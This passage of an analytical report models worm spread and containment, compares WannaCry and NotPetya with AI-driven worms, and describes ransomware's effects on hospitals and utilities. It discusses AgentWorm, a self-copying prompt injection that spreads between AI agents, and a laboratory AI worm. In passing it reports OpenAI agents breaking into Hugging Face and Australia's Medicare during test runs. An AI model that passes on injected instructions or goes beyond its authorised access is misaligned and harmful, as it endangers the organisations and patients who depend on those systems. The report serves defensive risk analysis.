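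How far a larger outbreak spreads depends on whether staff also repair the flaw when they clean a server. If they do, cleaned servers are immune, and the worm eventually runs out of targets. The share of servers that ever catch it, z, then satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where e is about 2.718. Each server faces an average of Rz infection attempts over the whole outbreak, and e^(−Rz) is its chance of escaping them all. The share infected is about 80%, or 160 hospitals, when R is 2, and about 18% when R is 1.1.

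If staff remove the worm but leave the flaw, servers can catch it again. The outbreak then settles at the level where each infected server causes exactly one new infection, which happens when a share of 1 − 1/R of the servers is infected. With R at 2, that share is half, so about 100 hospitals would have the worm at any time.

These are averages, and chance matters a great deal early in an outbreak. Even with R at 2, an outbreak that starts on one server dies out about half the time. Moore and colleagues simulated one fast worm 100 times, and after four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average but about 80% in the worst few runs.

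### Hubs and segmentation

Most computers in a hospital exchange data with a few others, but a server that distributes updates or checks passwords may connect to nearly all of them. Such a hub is more likely to catch an infection and can pass it to more machines. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examines how hubs change the threshold when cleaned machines can be reinfected.

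They used a spreading rate, λ (lambda), which is the rate at which infection passes along one link divided by the rate at which machines recover. If k is the number of links a machine has, and angle brackets mean an average over all machines, the outbreak dies out when λ is below

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

*Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* gives the threshold spreading rate, above which an infection can persist, as the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the squared number of links. Squaring gives a few highly connected machines, or hubs, a large effect on the threshold. Suppose that in a network of 10,000 machines, 9,900 have four links each and 100 have a hundred each. The average number of links is 4.96, the average square is 115.84, and the threshold is 0.043. If every machine had 4.96 links, the threshold would be 0.20. A worm can therefore survive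 in the network with hubs at about a fifth of the spreading rate it would need in the uniform one.

In an infinitely large "scale-free" network, where a hub can have any number of links, the threshold falls to zero and any infection can persist, though a weak one infects only a very small share of machines. For the network Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, their approximate formula gives an infected share of 7% when λ is 0.1 and about 0.25% when λ is 0.05.

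They thought this explained a puzzle in records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Some types typically survived for about 14 months at low levels, although antivirus software appeared within days or weeks. In the uniform model, that would require every such virus to have a spreading rate just above the threshold. An IBM study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), had attributed the slow spread of viruses to people swapping software mostly with others nearby, and noted that many viruses were below the threshold and never spread.

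Real networks are finite, so their largest hub has a limited number of links and the threshold stays above zero. For the kind of network in the 2001 study, the derivation in *Immunization of complex networks* gives a threshold of about 2/(m ln N), where m is the minimum number of links per machine, N is the number of machines and ln is the natural logarithm. With m at 3, the threshold is 0.097 for 1,000 machines and 0.048 for a million, compared with 0.17 if all machines had the same number of links. The gap is larger where hubs are more dominant. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* cites work in which the gap was at least tenfold for networks of more than 1,000 points.

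If engineers segment the network in the 10,000-machine example so that each hub has at most 20 links, the threshold rises from 0.043 to 0.21, about the same as in an evenly connected network. Protecting the hubs themselves also works. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* cites a result in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent an outbreak in a growing network. The two npm packages behind more than 60% of the traceable infections in November 2025 were hubs in this sense.

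Repairing the flaw while cleaning a machine matters because an unrepaired machine can be infected again. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that when machines become immune after infection, the threshold shrinks towards zero only in large networks with the most extreme hubs. When machines can be reinfected, this also happens in large networks with much less extreme hubs.

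### From seconds to days

SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, was the fastest worm anyone had seen. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. The Code Red worm of July 2001 infected more than 359,000 machines, but the number infected took about 37 minutes to double.

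Slammer spread fast because it could infect a machine with one short message, without waiting for a reply before sending the next. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but it took longer because the copies soon clogged the internet connections they were using.

In the simple model, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that each copy infected another machine about every 12 seconds. To bring R below one, people would have had to clean each infected machine in less time than that, on average. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and installing it was the only human response that could have made much difference to the spread.

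The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built was far slower. It started on one machine and had spread to about 20 more after seven days, making 21. If growth had been exponential throughout, the doubling time would be

7 × ln 2/ln 21 = 7 × 0.693/3.045 ≈ 1.6 days

The doubling time of 1.6 days is about 16,000 times longer than Slammer's. Nobody cleaned any machines during the experiment, so this figure reflects infection alone. At that rate, each copy infects another machine about every 2.3 days, which would give a hospital's staff a realistic chance of keeping R below one.

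The figure is rough because growth was not exponential. Guan and colleagues report that it was linear at first and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets, so the doubling time depends on when the calculation stops. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and the same calculation over those five days gives a doubling time of about 1.2 days. Guan and colleagues also warn that their timings may be faster than an attacker could achieve, because the worm had a shared pool of AI chips from the start.

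### AgentWorm's projected outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used a similar model to project how AgentWorm, their self-copying instructions for OpenClaw agents, would spread among 40,000 installations. Time passes in cycles of interaction. In each cycle an infected agent contacts k others, and each contact succeeds with probability a. Owners then clean a share c of the infected agents, which can catch the worm again. The reproduction number is

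R = ln(1 + ka)/−ln(1 − c)

Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle. In their experiments, *a* ranged from 0.40 for the most resistant model to 0.84 for the least. Using these values, *R* is ln 3/0.0513, or about 21, for the most resistant model and ln 5.2/0.0513, or about 32, for the least. Infection would level off at 95% to 97% of all agents.

They also tried cleaning half of the infected agents in every cycle. The worm still settled in 37% to 58% of the agents, and they concluded that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. That conclusion is too strong, because more cleaning does stop the worm in their own model. Setting R to one and solving for c gives

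c = 1 − 1/(1 + ka)

With a at 0.40, each infected agent becomes three in a cycle, itself and two new ones, so owners must clean two in three to get back to where they started. With a at 0.84 they must clean about 81%. The same formula gives the share that owners would have to clean for other numbers of contacts:

| Contacts per cycle | Most resistant model (a = 0.40) | Average of five models (a = 0.63) | Least resistant model (a = 0.84) |
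|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 46% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 86% | 89% |

Owners would find it hard to clean 67% to 81% of infected agents every cycle, because they may not know that anything is wrong. They could clean a smaller share if some agents were immune to the worm. With five contacts per cycle, cleaning half of the infected agents each cycle would be enough if 50% to 76% of all agents ran in the sandbox that blocked the worm in the experiments.

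These thresholds assume that owners can clean an agent in the same cycle it catches the worm. If new infections always lasted into the next cycle, no amount of cleaning would stop the spread, because each infected agent would already have infected two to four others.

### Guessed rates and uniform mixing

The success rates in this projection come from experiments, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the numbers of contacts or cleanings. They call five contacts conservative and describe 5% cleaning as occasional manual oversight. A cycle also has no fixed length in hours. Human owners might be able to clean two thirds of the infected agents per cycle if a cycle lasts a week, but not if it lasts a few minutes. The results depend heavily on these choices. In the table, reducing contacts from five to one more than halves the cleaning required for the most resistant model.

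The success rates may also be lower in real chat channels, as Zhang and colleagues expect. But their figures understate the spread in one respect, because they leave out agents that pass the worm on without running the attacker's command. Including those agents raises the cleaning threshold for the most resistant model from 67% to 73%.

Assuming uniform mixing can overstate or understate an outbreak. An agent that talks to the same five colleagues every day soon runs out of new agents to infect, so a real outbreak could be slower and smaller than projected. But a busy channel or a popular add-on acts as a hub, and may start an outbreak even when the average number of contacts is too low to start one. Wang and Saxena calculated that if ten agents read the same channel, one compromised agent could start an outbreak even when they all run the model that best resisted hidden instructions in a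 published test. With ten readers, R exceeds one if more than one reader in ten falls for the message and passes it on.

*The Role of Directionality, Heterogeneity, and Correlations in Epidemic Risk and Spread* (Allard, Moore and colleagues, 2023) points out that most epidemic models also assume that whoever is most likely to spread an infection is also most likely to catch it. This assumption does not hold for software packages, because a supplier can infect thousands of customers who cannot infect it. In the November npm wave, an infected laptop with no publishing token passed the worm to nobody. Kephart and White's one-way links suit this kind of spread better than the uniform model does.

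### How quickly and widely containment must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines to find out what it would take to limit infection to 1% of them for 24 hours. They compared two defenses: blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected, and filtering out any message that contained the worm's code.

Blocking infected machines worked only if every machine on the internet was notified of each new infection within 20 minutes. An infected machine took about that long to infect another, so this is the R = 1 threshold again. Filtering out the worm's code allowed two hours, because one sample was enough to stop every copy. If the worm searched for victims ten times faster, even limiting it to 10% of machines required blocking within three minutes or filtering within 18. If it searched a hundred times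 faster, filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

Those results assume that everyone takes part. When Moore and colleagues simulated 75% of customer networks filtering the Code Red-like worm after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers held infections below 5% of those machines, because most traffic passes through these providers.

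Faster worms spread through even a small gap in coverage. The 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between individual machines, but a worm ten times faster than Code Red infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. Each machine infected by such a worm can infect about 28 others an hour. If 1.1% of routes stay open, that rate falls to about one every three hours, which is enough for the outbreak to keep growing all day if nobody is cleaning machines.

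The Slammer worm struck while this study was awaiting publication. Many organisations began filtering its traffic within an hour, which reduced the load on their networks but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

An AI worm that takes days to double leaves defenders much more time, but it would be harder to filter because it writes a different attack for each machine. Moore and colleagues note that if every infected machine needed its own filter, filtering would work no better than blocking. A hospital would then have to find and isolate infected machines one by one, and a single forgotten connection between its office and ward networks could undo much of that work.

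### What the model leaves out

The model treats β and γ as fixed, but an attacker can change both. A worm might try stolen passwords after engineers repair the flaw it was using, which would raise β again just as the outbreak seemed to be ending. It could also lower γ by hiding. Slammer was easy to notice because it sent so much traffic. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warn in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped once it had infected everything it could, and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. A falling count of new infections can therefore mean that defenders are containing the worm or that it has finished spreading.

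The number of infected machines does not measure the harm. Slammer carried no destructive code and probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, but it disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and led to cancelled flights. Most of the disruption came from infected machines flooding the networks around them, so computers that never caught the worm also lost their connections. The model does not count those computers, or any other healthy system that stops because it depends on an infected one. In a hospital, a worm on 300 office computers might do less harm than one on the single server that sends blood-test results to the wards.

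## WannaCry and NotPetya as the model for an outbreak

Unlike Slammer, which caused disruption without any destructive code, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms locked or wiped the computers they reached. They struck less than seven weeks apart in 2017, and both disrupted hospitals. Guan and colleagues compare their AI-driven worm with these two.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began spreading at about 8 am UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. On each computer it encrypted the files, demanded about $300 in bitcoin and searched the local network and the internet for more machines to infect. Nobody had to open an attachment, because the worm exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency had built a tool called EternalBlue to attack that flaw, and the Shadow Brokers, a hacking group, had leaked it online a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch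 on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak.

The WannaCry worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official report on how it hit England's National Health Service (NHS). It also hit the German railway Deutsche Bahn and Renault's car factories, TechCentral reported.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at only 34 of them. Most of the other 46 shut down their own systems as a precaution or lost access to records and test results they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. Some hospitals could not send scan results to the doctors treating the patients, and five had to divert emergency patients.

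The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at 19,494. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom. In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that WannaCry had cost the NHS £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

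Basic precautions would have prevented most of WannaCry's damage to the NHS. Every infected NHS organisation had computers that were unpatched or ran a version of Windows Microsoft no longer supported. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, and the health service's technology agency had sent trusts two alerts telling them to install it. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched machines. Before the attack, the agency had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

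### The accidental kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. His post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came back from lunch to find reports of attacks on hospitals across the country. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address. He did this routinely, because his employer, Kryptos Logic, tracks infected computers by taking over addresses that malware contacts. He had registered several thousand in the previous year.

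Before doing anything else, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. If it got an answer, it shut down; otherwise it encrypted the computer's files and spread. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address at about 4 pm British time, which stopped new infections from locking computers, but he did not know it. That evening a colleague told him that the registration had set off the encryption, while another researcher had concluded the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by blocking the address on his test machine and running the worm again. This time it locked the machine, which confirmed that the registration had been preventing the encryption.

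Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Researchers often run malware in a sealed environment that answers every web request, so an answer from a non-existent address would suggest the worm was in one. Once the address existed, copies of the worm all over the world got an answer and shut down.

Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm locked a few hundred thousand computers before Marcus Hutchins registered its kill-switch domain, and reached another 2 to 3 million over the next two weeks without harming them. Hutchins has since given a range of 3 to 16 million computers, but the upper figure counts repeat infections of the same machines. Kryptos Logic thought the worm could have infected tens of millions without the kill switch.

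The kill switch was fragile. Attackers flooded the company's servers with traffic, and if the address had gone offline, new infections would have started locking computers again. Some network operators may also have blocked the address as suspicious, which would have left their users exposed. The kill switch also did not repair the flaw. Hutchins writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that a server newly connected to the internet will still receive infection attempts from WannaCry.

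### NotPetya

NotPetya arrived on 27 June 2017 in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that most Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. Linkos Group, a small family-run company in Kyiv, made the program. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast Darknet Diaries that attackers had taken over the company's update server and used it to send the worm to customers.

Once inside a network, NotPetya copied passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other computers. If an administrator had logged in to one infected computer, the worm could reach even fully patched machines across the network. It used EternalBlue on machines it could not log in to. It demanded $300 from each victim, but paying was useless because nobody could recover the files.

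NotPetya hit about 90% of the computers at Oschadbank, one of Ukraine's largest banks. Greenberg counts 22 banks, six power companies, two airports and four hospitals in Kyiv among the victims. Cash machines stopped working across the country, and so did card payments on the Kyiv metro. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. But the worm reached more than 60 other countries, largely through companies with offices or partners there.

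Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on at least one computer in its Odesa office. That was enough for NotPetya to disable all of Maersk's roughly 49,000 Windows computers and stop work at 17 of its port terminals. More than 100 servers stored the staff's logins and permissions, and each was a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Staff flew that server's data to England by way of Nigeria, and Maersk had a working network again after about nine days.

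NotPetya had no known kill switch. Many organisations turned off their own networks, usually after the worm had infected most of their machines. Ukraine's health ministry disconnected early and probably escaped severe damage. The government announced the next day that the attack was over.

In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility. The worm had also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, so if Russia was responsible, it failed to keep the damage away from its own economy.

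### Where the $10 billion comes from

When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya, it spoke only of "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The commonly cited figure of $10 billion comes from Greenberg's reporting later that year, which attributed it to a White House assessment but did not show how officials had calculated it.

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, has tried to trace the money. His article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative adds up the losses with a known source:

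| Victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, an American drug company | $1.7 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion |
| FedEx and its subsidiary TNT | $1 billion |
| Ukraine | Up to $560 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Total, after rounding | $4.9 billion |

These figures come from different kinds of sources. Merck's is based on insurance data, while Maersk's is the company's own estimate, which Fortune (2018) gives as "up to $300 million". Darknet Diaries puts Maersk's cost at $350 million. The total also depends on when the companies reported their losses. In September 2017, Cybereason added up the losses announced by then and got only $892.5 million, including $300 million for a single quarter at FedEx.

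Johansmeyer assumes that the remaining victims lost little, because large public companies would have had to disclose serious losses. If so, about half of the $10 billion has no known source. Small and private firms may have lost some of it, and companies' financial reports leave out their customers' losses. About $5 billion is reasonably well documented, but the $10 billion total is an official estimate that outsiders cannot check.

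### Ransomware since 2017

Most serious ransomware attacks since then have not been worms that spread across the internet. As Hutchins describes them, attackers get into one computer, often with automated tools or by buying access from another criminal. People then take over and look for an administrator's credentials, which they use to install ransomware across the whole network. Locking more machines lets them demand a larger ransom.

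Contagion usually stops at the organisation the attackers broke into. They have what they need to negotiate, and they must break in again to reach another victim. In the epidemic model, the reproduction number can be high inside the organisation and close to zero outside it. Uncontrolled spread also earned little money. By mid-June 2017, WannaCry's victims had made 327 payments worth about $130,000 in total.

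These attacks can still be very fast. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account, according to the security company CrowdStrike, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average had been falling since before ChatGPT appeared and sees little evidence that AI caused the decline. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his security advice but objects that he trusts these times while dismissing CrowdStrike's figure for the growth in AI-assisted attacks, even though both come from the same data.

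The break-in at Hugging Face looked more like one of these attacks than like WannaCry. OpenAI's agents spread widely inside one company but did not use its servers to infect its customers.

### Where the comparison overstates the danger

The table compares the 2017 worms with the agents that attacked Hugging Face and with the laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya | Agents at Hugging Face | Laboratory AI worm |
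|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of attack | One Windows flaw | Poisoned update, stolen passwords, same Windows flaw | Chosen during the attack | Chosen for each machine |
| Age of the Windows patch | 59 days | 105 days | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Speed | Worldwide within hours | Whole companies within hours | Under 13 hours from foothold to wide administrator access | About five days to half of 33 machines |
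| Computing needed | An ordinary Windows computer | An ordinary Windows computer | OpenAI's servers | A powerful AI chip |
| Purpose | Ransom | Destruction | Passing a test | Spreading, for research |
| Way to stop it centrally | Registering a web address | None known | Ending the runs | None in the design, apart from the researchers' safeguards |

An AI-driven worm spreads far more slowly than a conventional one because its model has to work out each attack. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes AI agents as working "at machine speed and global scale". That description is fair when agents are compared with human hackers, since one person can run many agents at once, but not when they are compared with a conventional worm.

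The first NHS trusts reported problems late on Friday morning, but health officials did not decide who would lead the response until 6:45 pm, after Hutchins had registered the address. The delay would have mattered much less if the worm had taken days to spread.

Agents also need much more computing power than WannaCry, a program of less than four megabytes that could run on an office computer. A hospital that cut its internet connection could leave an AI worm without its model, unless the worm had taken over a machine inside the hospital with a chip that could run the model. Disconnecting could have made WannaCry worse, because it would still have locked computers that could not reach the kill switch.

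Agents run by an AI company have a better kill switch than WannaCry did, because the company can end their runs. But someone first has to find out whose agents they are, which took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face case.

The 2017 worms also locked or wiped computers automatically, whereas the agents in the known incidents had no such aim. If agents like these spread as widely, most of the computers they entered would probably keep working, but hospitals might still close. More than half of the NHS trusts that WannaCry disrupted had not reported an infection, and many had shut down their own systems. Staff who found an unknown agent on their network might do the same.

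Hutchins doubts that AI is good enough at hacking to cause a large outbreak. He cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and this autumn one hacker's agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites for an estimated $50 each. Although breaking into a website is easier than taking over a network, Hutchins's figures are already a poor guide to what AI attacks cost.

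### Where it understates the danger

A hospital could stop WannaCry by installing one patch. NotPetya got around patching by using stolen passwords, although Guan and colleagues write that patching has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of worms. Their own AI worm has many more ways to break in. On average, it succeeded in 52% of attempts on machines with documented software flaws and 55% of attempts on machines with problems such as weak passwords or bad settings. One of the flaws they planted was the one WannaCry exploited using EternalBlue. Patching it would have protected that machine from WannaCry, but an AI worm could have tried another method.

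AI could also shorten the time available for patching. The laboratory worm used published descriptions to attack flaws that had become public only weeks earlier. This would make little difference to a hospital that still lacks a patch after two months, because WannaCry would have infected it too. It would newly endanger careful hospitals that test a patch for two or three weeks before installing it. A worm that found unknown flaws by itself would leave them no time to patch. Kryptos Logic said WannaCry could have done far more damage if it had appeared before Microsoft's patch.

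Hutchins replies that AI mostly automates attacks that defenders already understand. Protecting stored passwords, giving each computer a different administrator password and segmenting the network would hinder a worm whichever flaw it used. These measures would have limited NotPetya, but the NHS inspections suggest that many hospitals would struggle to adopt them.

An AI worm that runs on hijacked computers might have no kill switch. WannaCry had one, apparently left in by mistake. Guan and colleagues built in a check that stops their worm from running outside the test network, but a criminal would have no reason to include one. In Guan and colleagues' design, surviving copies can also reinfect cleaned machines.

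The comparison is closest, and most worrying, for coding agents that can release software. The attackers behind NotPetya had to break into Linkos Group before they could reach its customers. A coding agent at a similar supplier may already have permission to publish updates, so an attacker who hijacked it could skip that step. The attacker could also use a conventional worm like NotPetya instead of an AI worm. If a hijacked agent at the hospital scheduling supplier put one into an update, it would spread at the speed of ordinary malware, and cutting off the agent's access to its model would not stop it.

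## How computer failures disable hospitals, utilities and banks

A destructive update like that would close a hospital ward only if it disabled something the ward could not manage without for long. Hospitals, utilities and banks depend on different computers and cope with their failure in different ways. But managers in all three sometimes stop the service themselves because they do not know how far an intruder has got.

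### Hospitals on paper

Computer failures disrupt a hospital soonest when they hit the systems that carry patient records, laboratory results, scans and appointment lists between departments. Ventilators and operating lights keep working, but a doctor who cannot see yesterday's blood test has to repeat it, wait or decide without it.

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs or funds the country's public hospitals, lost the use of most of its computer systems in May 2021. On 18 March, someone there had opened a malicious email attachment, which let attackers in. The HSE's antivirus software detected suspicious activity on 31 March, but staff had set it to monitor threats, not block them. Early on 14 May, the attackers activated the Conti ransomware, and the HSE shut down its systems nationwide to contain it.

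The ransomware encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems, according to a briefing by HHS, the US health department. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper. The Stack reports that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. The HSE's chief operations officer was most worried about diagnosis, because hospitals had lost the systems they used for CT and other scans. The attack also cut social workers off from the records of about 20,000 children and families.

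On 20 May the criminals posted a link to a key that unlocked the files. Without it, recovery would have taken "considerably longer", according to an independent review cited in the Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. The HSE would probably have lost much data too, because it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally, according to SC Media. Even with the key, the HSE needed 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70 for such incidents, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). If a coding agent wiped the same systems by mistake, there would be no key to recover the files.

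A shorter crisis began at the AZ Monica hospital in Antwerp on 13 January 2026, when the hospital found a serious disturbance in its systems and shut down the servers at both its sites. It cancelled at least 70 operations that day and moved seven patients, some of them critically ill, to another hospital. Its emergency department ran at reduced capacity, and the mobile teams that treat people at the scene of an accident were unavailable. Staff worked mostly on paper for three weeks, until the hospital restarted its electronic records.

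In February 2024, a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company American hospitals relied on, caused them problems even though their own computers still worked. Change, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion health transactions a year, mostly by passing claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers. Attackers used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they launched ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop it spreading.

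The Change Healthcare outage disrupted pharmacies and hospitals nationwide because they depended on the company's services. Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance covered, so some patients paid the full price or left without their medicine. Hospitals could not get treatments approved or send out bills. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported an effect on patient care and 94% reported a financial one. Many switched to rival claims services or sent claims on paper. Pharmacy claims were mostly working again within a few weeks, but Change did not fully restore its main claims service until November. In the meantime, its parent company, UnitedHealth, lent about $9 billion to hospitals and practices, some of which had little cash in reserve.

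### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Cancelled operations are easy to count, but deaths are harder to attribute to an attack because hospital patients die for many reasons. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best estimate. It linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A working paper of the same title by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes the study design and reports 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

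Comparing patients in hospital on the day of an attack with patients who had recently left would be misleading. People with serious illnesses stay longer, so the patients present on any given day are sicker than average, with or without an attack. The researchers therefore measured that gap twice, once at the attacked hospitals and once at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and subtracted one from the other:

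effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

| Symbol | Share of patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|
| A₁ | Attacked hospitals, patients already there when the attack began |
| A₀ | Attacked hospitals, patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks |
| B₁ | Comparison hospitals, patients there on the same date |
| B₀ | Comparison hospitals, patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks |

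Neprash and colleagues also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. In their appendix, they report that the death rate increased by 1.27 percentage points, or 34%, relative to an average of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that attackers hit later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%. These increases amount to about one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in hospital when the attack began.

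The estimate's standard errors imply that the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.3 points. Leaving out two attacks that each hit many hospitals lowered the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points. A bigger problem is that the working paper found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients who died in hospital may have been close to death already, or the 30-day figures may include too many unrelated deaths to show the effect.

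The number of patients also fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and outpatient revenue from scans by 44%, which fits the accounts from Ireland and Antwerp. McGlave and colleagues also found a larger rise in deaths among Black patients, of about 2.2 points, but that figure comes from the earlier version of the analysis. A separate University of Minnesota study suggests attacks may do more harm at rural hospitals, which often have weak finances and older, sicker patients.

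Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom attacked hospitals turned away, and death rates at the nearby hospitals did not rise significantly. This is reassuring about an attack on one hospital or a small chain, but it is a poor guide to a failure at all 200 hospitals that use the same scheduling software, because many patients might then have no working hospital nearby. However, ransomware often keeps systems down for weeks, while a supplier may be able to reverse a faulty update in hours. The mortality figures would overstate the harm from such a short outage.

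### A coding agent's route into a hospital

A coding agent could plausibly reach most of the systems that failed in these attacks, because suppliers write and update those systems. The scheduling supplier's agent can reach 200 hospitals without having any of their passwords. Infusion pumps and ventilators are harder to reach, because makers of medical devices generally have to test and document a software change before they release it.

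Faults at shared suppliers have reached hospitals. According to Business Standard, Microsoft's email service failed for about 24 hours on 12 November 2026, and staff in British hospitals and GP surgeries lost email and other systems they used to share patient information. Microsoft blamed a problem on its servers and found no sign of an attack. But nobody appears to have traced a ward closure to a coding agent. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare in June entered a data portal, not a system doctors use to treat patients.

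### Office computers and control systems

A utility usually has an office network, which handles email, billing and customer records, and an operational technology network, which opens breakers, runs pumps and reads pressure gauges. Firewalls separate the two, often with a buffer network in between, so that production figures can reach the office but office computers can't send commands back. Many plants also have independent safety devices that trip a breaker or shut a valve when a reading leaves the safe range, regardless of the control software's commands.

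The separation is seldom complete, because engineers log in from home, equipment makers connect to carry out maintenance, and managers want live data. Control systems are also hard to repair. Business Standard notes that energy companies cannot simply switch them off to install a patch. A flaw that an office would fix in a week may therefore remain in a substation for years.

Four attacks show how much depends on which side of the divide an intruder reaches, and on what the operators do next.

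| Attack | Systems hit | Service lost | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Office and control networks of three regional power companies | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Controls of one transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | Office network | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the East Coast's fuel | Five days to restart, longer for supplies to recover |
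| Poland, December 2025 | Control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms, and computers at a heat and power plant | No loss of power or heat | Not applicable |

The attack on Colonial Pipeline caused the longest stoppage, though it is not known to have touched operational technology. Criminals entered the company's office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. When an employee found the ransom note on 7 May, Colonial shut the whole pipeline within about an hour because it could not tell whether the ransomware had reached the controls. Staff ran a few sections by hand while investigators checked the rest. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations in the south-eastern states ran dry. Colonial paid the criminals about $4.4 million for a decryption key.

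In 2015, attackers reached the control systems of power companies in Ukraine. They had spent months in the companies' office networks and stolen the credentials that staff used to log in to the control systems. They then opened breakers from the operators' screens, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. A year later, a different attack used malware that sent the commands automatically.

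Both times, engineers got the power back quickly by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Restoring the computers took much longer. More than two months after the 2015 attack, staff still had to work some breakers manually. This fallback depends on having enough people who know the equipment, so a utility that has automated its substations and cut its field crews might be slower. It also depends on the equipment being intact, because a large replacement transformer can take a year or more to arrive. The security company Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to disable a device that protects the lines from damage.

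The Polish attack took place on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator lost remote contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, which serves almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers. If the program had worked, homes might have lost heating in winter, and elderly people and small children would have been most at risk.

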